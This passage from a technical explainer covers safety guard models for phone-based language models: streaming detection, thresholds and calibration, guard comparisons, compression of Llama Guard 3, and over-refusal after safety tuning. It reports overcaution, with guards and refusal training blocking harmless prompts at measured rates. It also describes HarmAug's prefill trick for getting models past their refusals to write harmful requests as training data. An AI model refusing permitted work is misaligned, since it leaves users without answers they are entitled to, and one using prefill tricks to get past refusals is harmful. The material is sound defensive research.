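To train this version, the Qwen team needed to know where each harmful response first became harmful. They cut the response after each token and had several models continue it many times. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text up to that token was already unsafe, because a harmless opening can often lead to a harmful continuation. The team marked the first token that passed both tests as the start of the harm.

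In about 86% of 813 responses, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. Streaming reduces accuracy somewhat because the guard has to classify a response before it is complete. Across six English sets of responses, the smallest streaming version averaged an F1 of 78.8%, compared with 81.3% for the generative version of the same size.

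A streaming guard can also stop a response that would have remained harmless, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the dangerous part. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a response that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Their guard, HaloGuard 2.0, stops a response when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. With scores of 0.40, 0.72, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.74, it would stop at the fifth token. The single-token rule lets the guard catch harmful answers that are only a word or two long.

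Detecting harm earlier can lower overall accuracy. The released HaloGuard 2.0 averages the weights of the first version and a version trained on the paired responses. In an earlier round of development, using the second version alone raised recall on harm that begins partway through from 47.6% to 72.6%, but lowered the average F1 from 81.0% to 76.3%. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) proposes forecasting whether a response will become harmful instead of looking for the point where it does.

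Even a good streaming guard lets through the tokens between the start of the harm and its detection, so Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text if an app cannot tolerate any leak. Many on-device features can avoid the problem because their replies are short enough to check in full before the user sees them. Apple's mail prompt, for example, sets a limit of 50 words.

### One borderline answer at two thresholds

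Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the generator names the products and the gas they release. The user probably wants to avoid an accident, but the same answer would help someone who wanted to make the gas. If the guard's logit for "unsafe" is 0.5 higher than its logit for "safe", the score is 0.62. The system then blocks the answer if the threshold is 0.5 but shows it to the user if the threshold is 0.7.

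The table shows how the same change could affect results across many requests. It uses the hypothetical guard from the earlier F1 example and assumes that 12 of the harmful requests and 27 of the harmless ones score between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% | 80% | 71% |
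| 0.7 | 32 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 79% | 68% | 73% |

Raising the threshold to 0.7 prevents 27 false blocks and lets 12 more harmful requests through. F1 rises slightly, but 0.7 is not necessarily better, because F1 does not measure how serious each mistake is.

A developer who can put rough costs on the two mistakes can work out a threshold. Let M be the cost of a miss, B the cost of a false block, and p the probability that the text is harmful. Passing the text has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when:

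p > B / (B + M)

If a miss and a false block are equally harmful, the threshold should be 0.5. If a miss is nine times as harmful, it should be 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense only if a false block is more than twice as harmful as a miss, which could be true for mild profanity in a message summary but hardly for instructions for a weapon. Zeng and colleagues warn that ShieldGemma may be too conservative when it filters responses and advise developers to adjust the threshold for each use.

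### Whether the score is a real probability

That rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 really are harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine guards and 12 datasets. They sorted each guard's predictions into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

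Calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all predictions) × |share correct − average confidence|

A group of predictions with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 15 points. The lowest average error for any guard was 14.4 points on prompts and 11.4 on responses. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on one test set with more than 90% confidence. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changes few decisions, so a developer has less control than the invented table suggests.

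One remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. A gap of 4 between the logits gives a probability of 98%, but dividing the logits by 2 reduces that to 88%. Scaling does not change the order of the scores or any decision at a threshold of 0.5, so it helps only a developer who uses a different threshold. Choosing the constant requires labeled examples, ideally from the app's own users, and these are hard to collect when the phone keeps no record of requests. Another remedy, contextual calibration, needs no labeled examples. It estimates how much a guard favors one label regardless of the text and corrects for it. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better on responses and contextual calibration worked better on prompts.

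A guard can also rank texts well and still perform badly at its threshold. Researchers measure ranking with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Apple researchers Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues gave a 300-million-parameter prompt guard an extra round of training. Its AUPRC on ToxicChat rose from 0.737 to 0.783, but its F1 fell from 69% to 57%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC of the guards compared but a lower F1 than a competitor on two sets of prompts. A better threshold might fix this without a larger guard.

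Qwen3Guard offers a coarser control, a third label called "controversial". The Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and gave this label to texts on which the models disagreed. Strict mode treats controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. On the prompts in Aegis, a test set with a demanding policy, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.9% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, which is more permissive, its F1 was 65.1% in strict mode and 77.7% in loose mode. The model's reported average of 88.1% on English prompts uses whichever mode was better for each test set. An app has to choose a mode in advance, so the more relevant figure is the average with one mode fixed, which is just under 85% for either mode.

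### Small guards against large ones

Different papers often use different prompts and thresholds to score guards. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) avoided some of these differences in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* by running 15 guards in one test setup. The table shows F1 scores for three guard families at two sizes each and for the 2-billion-parameter SingGuard. Aegis 2.0 is an English set of prompts and responses, and Oblakov and colleagues assembled the Russian requests themselves.

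| Guard | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | ToxicChat | Russian requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 85% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 37 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86% | 84% | 58% | 80% | 153 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 86% | 77% | 53% | 78% | 17 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 85% | 78% | 55% | 81% | 72 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 73% | 61% | 18% | 48% | 21 ms |
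| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76% | 64% | 30% | 61% | 63 ms |
| SingGuard | 2 billion | 84% | 82% | 54% | 87% | 53 ms |

On Aegis 2.0, the larger model in each family scores at most 3 points higher than the smaller one, and the larger YuFeng-XGuard does slightly worse on prompts. The choice of family matters more. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, by 9 points on prompts and 18 on responses. This matters for phones because the compressed guard in the next section is built from the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which is well behind newer guards of similar size.

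The test has some weaknesses. Oblakov and colleagues develop their own guard (omitted from the table). They ran each guard once and submitted responses without the accompanying prompts. The times are useful only as ratios, since a phone would be slower.

Published scores for the six English response sets show a similar pattern. Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode averages 81.3% with 0.6 billion parameters and 83.6% with either 4 or 8 billion. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion, averages 80.9%. HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.6% with 0.8 billion, but this overstates its performance because Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on the same six sets and designed its second round of training around its errors on them. They did keep the test items out of the training data.

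HaloGuard 2.0 also makes many mistakes that these averages don't show. Over all 12,347 responses in the six sets, it wrongly flagged 14.3% of the safe ones and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. Difficult cases are far more common in test sets than in ordinary phone use, so its false positive rate in an app would probably be lower. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to differences in policy, so some of the errors counted here may not be the guard's. A lead of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better than another.

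Small guards did well in other recent work. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that its 0.6-billion-parameter model had the second-highest average F1 on prompts, ahead of several 4-billion-parameter models. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that came within 1.7 points of the best average on prompts, although some of the guards it was compared with were at least 23 times its size. When Ilin and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral in the same way, the smaller model had the higher F1 on WildGuard's prompts, 79% against 74%. Both did very poorly on ToxicChat, at 23% and 21%.

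A guard's accuracy seems to depend largely on its training data. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) started from a 3-billion-parameter base model that flagged none of the violations in a test of detailed harm categories. Training on public safety data raised recall to 46%, and adding examples written to separate similar categories raised it to 95%. The finished guard matched gpt-oss-safeguard's average F1 of 84.9% on a broad collection of text tests. In *UniGuard* (2026), increasing the model's size from 0.6 billion parameters to 4 or 8 billion only marginally improved performance on formats the guard had not seen in training.

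Larger guards still do better on some kinds of text. *TRACE* (2026), a test built around models that write out their reasoning, found that larger models within the same guard family were consistently better at detection. On a detailed Chinese test in *CHILLGuard* (2026), a guard with 1.7 billion parameters scored roughly 8 points below its 8-billion-parameter version. On the Russian requests in the table, the larger Qwen3Guard missed 8% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for the smaller one, and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless requests, compared with 7%. In the Qwen team's own results on toxic prompts in many languages, the smaller model scored 74.8% and the larger 85.0%. A developer whose app works only in English would therefore lose little by choosing a guard of around 0.6 billion parameters, but that choice could noticeably increase both misses and false blocks for users who write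 in other languages.

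## Shrinking a guard model to run on a phone

A guard with 1 billion parameters takes up about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight. Phones such as the iPhone 15 and the Pixel 8 Pro have 6 to 12 GB of memory and usually let an app use only a small part of it, as Lee, Seong and colleagues point out in *HarmAug* (2024). A developer can compress an existing guard or train a much smaller classifier to imitate one.

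Meta took the first approach with Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, a 440 MB guard released in 2024 that stores its weights as 4-bit integers ("INT4"). In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024) describe how they made the model.

### From 2.8 GB to 440 MB

Fedorov and colleagues started with Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about 1.2 billion parameters. The model uses one large table both to turn input tokens into vectors (lists of numbers) and to score possible output tokens. The phone software they chose could not share the table between these two jobs, so the model needed a second copy, which brought it to 1.5 billion parameters and 2.8 GB.

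They began by removing whole layers. Each of the model's 16 layers adds an update to the vector that represents a token. To find the layers that change it least, the researchers compared the vector entering a layer, x_in, with the vector leaving it, x_out:

Cosine similarity = average of (x_in · x_out) / (|x_in| × |x_out|)

The numerator is the inner product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A layer that turns (3, 4) into (3, 5) has a similarity of 0.995, while a layer that turns (3, 4) into (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. A value near 1 means that the layer barely changes the vector's direction, so removing it should do little damage. Fedorov and colleagues cut four layers and kept 12. (Their text says that layers with low similarity can go, but their reasoning requires high similarity.)

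They also narrowed the layers that remained. Each layer contains a small network that expands the vector into 8,192 values, called neurons, and then combines them. The researchers estimated the average of each neuron's squared value, E[h²], over a few thousand batches of 256 examples. A neuron that stays close to 0 contributes little, so they used this measure to cut each network to 6,400 neurons. The model now had 1.12 billion parameters and took up 2.1 GB.

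The next step was quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each group of 256 weights shares a scale s, calculated from the largest weight in the group:

s = largest |weight| / 7.5

Stored integer = weight / s, rounded and limited to the range −8 to 7

Weight used = s × stored integer

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, s is 0.02. A weight of 0.033 becomes the integer 2, and the guard calculates with 0.04. The largest weight would round to 8, but the limit reduces it to 7, so the guard uses 0.14.

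Such errors add up over a billion weights. Fedorov and colleagues therefore used quantization-aware training, which applies the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. The method therefore treats the slope as 1. Storing the main layers in 4 bits reduced the model from 2.1 GB to 0.9 GB. The inputs to these layers use 8 bits, with a new scale for every token.

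The input table, which held 23% of the remaining weights, was still at 16 bits. Rounding it to 4 bits, without special training, hardly affected accuracy and brought the size down to 0.5 GB.

The last cut works only for a model that needs very few output tokens. A general language model scores about 128,000 possible tokens at each step, but this guard uses only 20: "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 for the harm categories, and four formatting tokens. Dropping the others shrank the output layer from 262.6 million weights to 40,960 and saved 131 MB, leaving a 440 MB model. This shouldn't reduce accuracy, because the guard never uses the missing tokens, but it does mean the guard can't explain its verdicts.

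To recover the accuracy lost along the way, Fedorov and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, although their introduction names Llama Guard 2. For each token of the verdict, the standard form of their training objective is:

Loss = −(sum over all tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v))

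If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% and "safe" 30%, the loss is lowest when the student gives the same probabilities. An ordinary label of "unsafe" would push the student toward 100%, and the student would not learn that the text was borderline. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary training. Fedorov and colleagues don't give the guard's scores before and after each of the other steps, so we can't tell how much each one reduced accuracy.

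### What compression did to accuracy

Fedorov and colleagues tested the shrunken model on Meta's internal data in nine languages. The table shows F1 followed by the false positive rate. The last row averages their figures for the eight non-English languages.

| Language | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Compressed guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% / 4.0% | 89.9% / 9.0% | 90.4% / 8.4% |
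| French | 94.3% / 3.6% | 93.9% / 1.2% | 87.3% / 7.2% |
| German | 87.7% / 3.2% | 85.1% / 6.0% | 84.7% / 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 86.0% / 6.0% | 79.8% / 10.8% | 84.4% / 11.2% |
| Indonesian | 91.5% / 4.8% | 87.5% / 8.3% | 83.3% / 12.1% |
| Average of eight | 88.8% / 4.0% | 85.4% / 8.1% | 84.5% / 10.9% |

In English, the compressed guard did slightly better than the uncompressed one. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless text it wrongly flags, rose in six of the eight other languages and stayed the same in Italian and Spanish. Fedorov and colleagues state that the compressed guard has a better F1 and false positive rate in five of the eight, but in their own results its false positive rate is not lower in any of them, and its F1 is equal or higher in four.

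For English, choosing a small model hurt performance far more than compressing it did. Of 1,000 harmless English items like those in the test, the compressed guard would flag 84 and the 8-billion-parameter guard 40. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between the uncompressed versions on 600 harmless prompts, chosen mainly because they resemble harmful ones. The 1-billion-parameter guard flagged 11.5% of them and the 8-billion-parameter guard 4.8%.

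Meta's internal test also probably overstates how well the guard works, because the test's categories match those the guard learned. GPT-4, which was not trained on Meta's policy, had an F1 of only 80.5% in English. The uncompressed 1-billion-parameter guard did very poorly on ToxicChat, which follows a different policy. Fedorov and colleagues warn that the guard may lack the up-to-date facts needed to judge defamation, intellectual property and election claims.

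Individual verdicts can also change while the average stays stable. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study by Dutta and colleagues in which quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of a model's answers between correct and incorrect, even when overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another study it cites, uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. Neither study tested guards, but a guard's uncertain verdicts are the ones closest to its threshold.

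Cruz Filho and colleagues saw a similar effect when they converted a guard with half a billion parameters to 8 bits after training. Its F1, averaged over seven harm categories, fell from 50.3% to 46.7%, which they attribute to shifts in borderline decisions. Quantization does not always have this effect. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) built a guard that checks the actions of an AI agent operating a phone. Storing it in 4 bits lowered the share of violations it stopped by at most 1.4 points. A developer therefore has to test the compressed version itself and may need to choose its threshold again.

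### The memory budget

If a phone's generator has 3 billion weights stored at 2 bits each, the weights take up 0.75 GB, and a 440 MB guard adds 59%. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 1.5 to 2 GB at 4 bits per weight, so the same guard would add 22% to 29%. The more a developer compresses the generator, the larger the guard's share becomes. Even 59% is well below the doubling that Alfarra and colleagues measured with a guard as large as its generator.

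These sums count only the weights. A running model also needs working memory, including a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has processed. Zhang and colleagues measured total memory on a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a processor for high-end phones. The weights of their 2-billion-parameter guard should take about 1 GB at 4 bits, but the guard used 3.67 GiB (about 3.9 GB) at its peak. Going from 8 bits to 4 saved only 0.12 GiB. A 1.6-billion-parameter guard built on a different model needed 1.10 GiB. Both guards process screenshots as well as text, so a text-only guard might need less. Still, a guard's file size is a poor guide to the memory it will use.

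A developer starting now could choose the smallest Qwen3Guard, a newer model that is more accurate than even the uncompressed 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard and would take only 0.3 GB at 4 bits. However, there seems to be no published test of its accuracy at 4 bits.

### Classifiers with less than half a billion parameters

A guard that only chooses a label doesn't need to generate text, so it can use an encoder, a network that processes the whole text at once and relates each word to the words on both sides of it. A small final layer turns the encoder's output into a score. Lee and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a 435-million-parameter encoder, to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Half of the training objective rewarded agreement with Llama Guard 3, and the other half agreement with the labels in the data.

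Lee and colleagues' main difficulty was a lack of varied harmful requests to train on, since language models usually refuse to write them. Their method, HarmAug, starts the model's answer with "I have an idea for a prompt:" and lets the model continue. This produced a request in 96.8% of attempts, compared with 13.0% without the opening. They generated 100,000 requests this way. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each one, and Llama Guard 3 labeled the results. The researchers also included each request with no answer, so that the guard would learn to check prompts alone.

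Across four test sets, the finished guard had an average F1 of 73.6%, compared with 70.8% for its teacher and 74.8% for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. It also ranked texts better than its teacher, with an AUPRC of 0.836 against 0.772. Part of that lead may come from the guard also having trained on data from the same collection as one of the four test sets. The new requests raised AUPRC by 0.040 but F1 by only 0.8 points, so a developer would need a well-chosen threshold to get most of the benefit.

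Average F1 fell as the encoder shrank further, to 70.9% with 184 million parameters, 67.8% with 142 million and 64.4% with 71 million. On ToxicChat, the largest version scored 62.8% and the smallest 43.2%. Guards between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters differ much less than this in English, so shrinking a guard starts to lower its performance sharply somewhere below half a billion parameters.

Better training data can make up some of the difference. Ilin and colleagues cleaned the data for Apple's 300-million-parameter guard by finding examples the model kept getting wrong. They altered the training objective so that these examples formed a distinct group, which they removed as probable labeling errors. F1 rose from 49.2% to 58.9% on ToxicChat and from 82.9% to 86.7% on WildGuard's prompts.

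Encoders are also fast. *GLiGuard* describes one with 0.3 billion parameters that takes its labels as part of the input and scores them all in a single pass. It can check for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, with up to 17 times lower latency than guards of 7 to 27 billion parameters. That comparison doesn't show how it would run on a phone. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested conditions closer to a phone's by timing a range of small guards on a desktop CPU, without a graphics card. They had trained the guards on about 75,000 prompts labeled by the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The F1 scores below are low partly because a guard got credit only for naming the right harm category.

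| Guard | Parameters | F1 on adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 4 million | 50.2% | 20.8% | 0.4 ms |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 59.6% | 20.7% | 8 ms |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 61.8% | 10.3% | 24 ms |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 56.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 59.8% | 11.5% | not measured |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 58.8% | 4.8% | not measured |

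Cruz Filho and colleagues consider DistilBERT the best compromise. It flagged 77.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 70.8% for the Qwen2.5 guard, and took a fifth of the time. But the Qwen2.5 guard may be the better choice for a phone assistant, because most requests are harmless and DistilBERT blocked nearly three times as many harmless prompts. The 128 ms figure is for the 8-bit version of the Qwen2.5 guard, but the accuracy figures are for the full-precision version.

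LiteLMGuard is smaller still, with 15 million parameters. Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained it to decide whether a generator should answer a prompt. On three phones (a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21), a decision took about 135 ms on average. This is much slower than the desktop time for MiniLM, which has more parameters. The software and prompts differed, but the gap is a reason not to treat desktop timings as phone timings.

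Nakka and colleagues placed the LiteLMGuard filter in front of seven small generators, three of which gave unsafe responses to more than 80% of direct harmful requests. The filter removed at least 87% of unsafe responses on average. It classified 94% of prompts correctly, but both test sets contained only harmful prompts, so this figure doesn't measure false blocks. The only evidence on false blocks comes from the researchers' own dataset, where the filter rejected 2.92% of acceptable prompts. Real users' prompts are likely to be more varied than those in this dataset. LiteLMGuard checks only prompts, so it can't catch unsafe responses to prompts it accepts.

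### Why a response check delays the display

Fedorov and colleagues ran their compressed guard on a Motorola Razr, using only the phone's main processor. It took up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token, then generated at least 30 tokens per second. A verdict such as "unsafe" with one category code is only about five tokens long, so generating it takes less than 0.2 seconds. Most of the delay comes from processing the instructions, the list of categories and the conversation. A longer conversation would take more time, and Fedorov and colleagues don't report the length of their test input.

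An app can save some of this time by processing the fixed instructions once and storing the result, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their guard still took a median of 4.7 seconds, partly because it analyzes a screenshot and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training it to reason more briefly roughly halved its output length but cut the average time by only 19%.

For responses, the guard's speed is often the smaller problem. An ordinary guard needs the complete response, so the user has to wait for the generator as well as the guard. Let n be the number of tokens in the response, r the generator's speed in tokens per second, and G the guard's processing time. Compared with showing the text immediately, the extra wait for the first word is roughly:

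Extra wait = n / r + G

*Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* cites tests in which phones ran models of this size at 5 to 15 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second, a 100-token reply takes 10 seconds to generate. If a guard then takes 2.5 seconds to check the full reply before the user sees any of it, the user waits an extra 12.5 seconds for the first word. Even an instantaneous guard would leave an extra wait of 10 seconds, or 30 seconds for a 300-token reply.

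A streaming guard such as Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids most of this wait. Holding back the latest 10 tokens adds about one second at the same generating speed. According to figures in *Predict, Don't React* and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the smallest streaming version is as accurate as its generative counterpart on prompts, with an average F1 of 84.7% in strict mode, but not on responses. However, a streaming guard has to run at the same time as the generator, and on a phone each may slow the other down.

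A prompt check causes less delay because the prompt is already complete when the check begins. Few users would notice LiteLMGuard's 135 ms, but a delay of 2.5 seconds before every reply would be noticeable. The app could hide part of that delay by starting the generator while the guard runs and discarding the text if the guard rejects the prompt. In features that never show partial text, the guard adds only its processing time. A phone can prepare a notification summary before the user looks at the screen, so the user may not notice even a slow response check.

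## Capability kept by light tuning and usefulness lost to false blocks

As Alfarra and colleagues' formula showed, a guard doesn't change the answers it passes, so the model loses no capability on those requests. The system becomes less useful when the guard blocks harmless requests, because those users get no answer.

### When a guard costs less than safety tuning

A rough calculation can compare the two losses. Let a be the average quality of a lightly tuned generator's answers to harmless requests, with refusals scored as zero, and let b be the same average for a safety-tuned version. Let f be the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks, and r the share that the safety-tuned version refuses.

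Usefulness with a guard = (1 − f) × a

Usefulness with safety tuning = (1 − r) × b

The guard is the better choice when:

f < 1 − (1 − r) × b / a

In Shi and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B, extra refusal training lowered the mathematics score by four points. If every task suffered the same proportional loss and the trained model refused no harmless requests, using a guard instead would leave the model more useful as long as b, the share of harmless requests the guard blocks, stayed below 5.7%. Their alternative training method lowered the score by half a point at most, which would reduce that limit to about 0.7%.

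A weaker generator gives everyone slightly worse answers, while a guard's false blocks don't affect most people but leave some requests with no useful answer at all. The blocked requests will often come from the same people, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder.

### Reasoning scores before and after safety training

The old concern that safety tuning weakens small models rests largely on a study by Bai and colleagues. They trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, so their results don't show how much training a model to refuse would weaken it on its own. In late 2026, Canale's review of how the alignment tax varies with model size still relied mainly on that study and an earlier one from the same company.

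The concern returned with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to *Safety Tax* (2025), training a model to reason made it less safe, and later safety training restored its safety but weakened its reasoning.

The most informative test on small models is in a more recent paper, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). *ThinkSafe* applied six safety training methods to seven reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It measured harmful responses on three test sets, refusals of safe prompts from XSTest, and accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions.

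The table shows three of the methods. DirectRefusal trains the model on refusals that follow a fixed line of reasoning, so it refuses at once. STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples with reasoning from a larger model. ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, resembles the context distillation that Meta used for Llama 2. The researchers tell the model that a prompt is harmful and instruct it to refuse, then collect the reasoning and refusal it writes. Llama Guard 3 filters out unsafe responses, and the model trains on the rest without the added instruction. The training data also includes the model's own answers to harmless prompts.

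| Qwen3 model | Added safety training | Harmful responses, average of three tests | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | None | 62.6% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| 0.6 billion | DirectRefusal | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| 0.6 billion | STAR-1 | 48.4% | 22.4% | 41.7% |
| 0.6 billion | ThinkSafe | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| 1.7 billion | None | 46.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
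| 1.7 billion | DirectRefusal | 26.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| 1.7 billion | STAR-1 | 30.6% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| 1.7 billion | ThinkSafe | 22.5% | 2.0% | 64.4% |
| 4 billion | None | 29.8% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| 4 billion | DirectRefusal | 24.2% | 32.0% | 74.3% |
| 4 billion | STAR-1 | 24.9% | 6.8% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | ThinkSafe | 5.8% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

All six methods lowered the smallest model's reasoning score, by 0.7 to 5.1 points. At 1.7 billion parameters, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.9 points to a very small gain, and at 4 billion, from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2.7. These figures suggest that a good method would lower the reasoning score of a generator of about 3 billion parameters, like Apple's, by little or nothing.

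The pattern did not hold in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model lost at most 1.9 points, while its 8-billion-parameter model lost up to 4.8. Small differences may also be due to chance. The AIME 2024 mathematics competition, one of the four reasoning tests, has only 30 problems but accounts for most of the 3.5 points that the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained from ThinkSafe.

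The source of the training data had a much larger effect. When Lee and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on safety data from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The two models are about the same size, so the score probably fell because the data differed from Qwen3's usual output. A developer can avoid much of this loss by generating the safety data with the model being tuned.

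Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and judged the harmful responses, which biases the results in ThinkSafe's favor. Lee and colleagues trained adapters instead of changing all the weights, and *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that this avoids the reasoning loss caused by full training. Lee and colleagues warn that ThinkSafe needs a model that can already recognize harmful requests, which one with no earlier safety training may be unable to do. The four reasoning tests don't measure how well a model follows instructions, which Alfarra and colleagues tested on a phone after the soft-prompt training covered in the next section.

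Studies of larger models also found that safety training often reduces capability only slightly. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary tasks, with safety examples making up 10% of the data. Compared with training on the tasks alone, accuracy usually fell by less than a point, and Llama 3's share of harmful responses fell from 6.28% to 0.58%. Mistral was an exception, losing 9 points on a test of pronouns. *aiXamine* (2026) found that overall scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then leveled off, but that the balance between safety and usefulness depended more on the post-training method than on size.

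### How stock refusals cause over-refusal

In Lee and colleagues' results, the choice of method affected over-refusal far more than it affected reasoning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model refused 61.6% of safe XSTest prompts after DirectRefusal and 2.0% after ThinkSafe.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of this problem to the way refusals begin. They trained base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with no earlier instruction tuning, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples each. In one version, the safety answers opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained why. In another, they contained only the explanation.

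With the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of the safe XSTest prompts. Removing the sentence raised this to 71%, and also naming the specific harmful act in the explanation raised it to 80%. Compliance with harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set, stayed between 2% and 4%, but on a second set it rose from 2% to as much as 6%. Llama's average score on general tests changed by less than a point. However, Qwen2.5 7B lost about 7 points on school mathematics when Kim and Kim removed the stock sentence.

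The models seem to have learned to connect the stock sentence with individual words. In another experiment, only the safety answers about stealing began with that sentence. Mistral 7B's compliance with harmless questions about stealing fell from 68% to 40%, a larger drop than for questions about drugs, killing, money or shooting. So some of the over-refusal after safety tuning comes from poorly written training answers, which a developer can fix without adding a guard.

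### What guards do to harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. The safe prompts include questions about how best to choke an opponent in judo and what suicide is. OR-Bench is a much larger, machine-written collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, and its "Hard" subset focuses on those that leading models tended to refuse. Both tests measure whether a safeguard can distinguish alarming words from harmful requests, not how often it would block an ordinary user.

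Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev as a guard for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a phone-sized generator. Jev returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. On its own, the generator answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. When Jev blocked every prompt it scored at 0.5 or higher, that share fell to 2.4%. But the share of safe XSTest prompts that went unanswered rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, or 27 prompts, and the guard caused 24 of those refusals.

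Larger models show the same effect. In *ALIGNBEAM*, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) added Llama Guard to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals of standard HarmBench prompts rose from 15.0% to 98.2%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose sharply. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter guard on 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones.

| Study | Harmless prompts | Refused without the guard | Refused with the guard |
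|---|---|---|---|
| Cognetti and Krishnamachari | XSTest, safe prompts | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| Chawla and colleagues | OR-Bench-Hard | 11.0% | 34.5% |
| Chawla and colleagues | Harmless prompts from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 38.0% |
| *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Matched harmless prompts | 8% | 26% |

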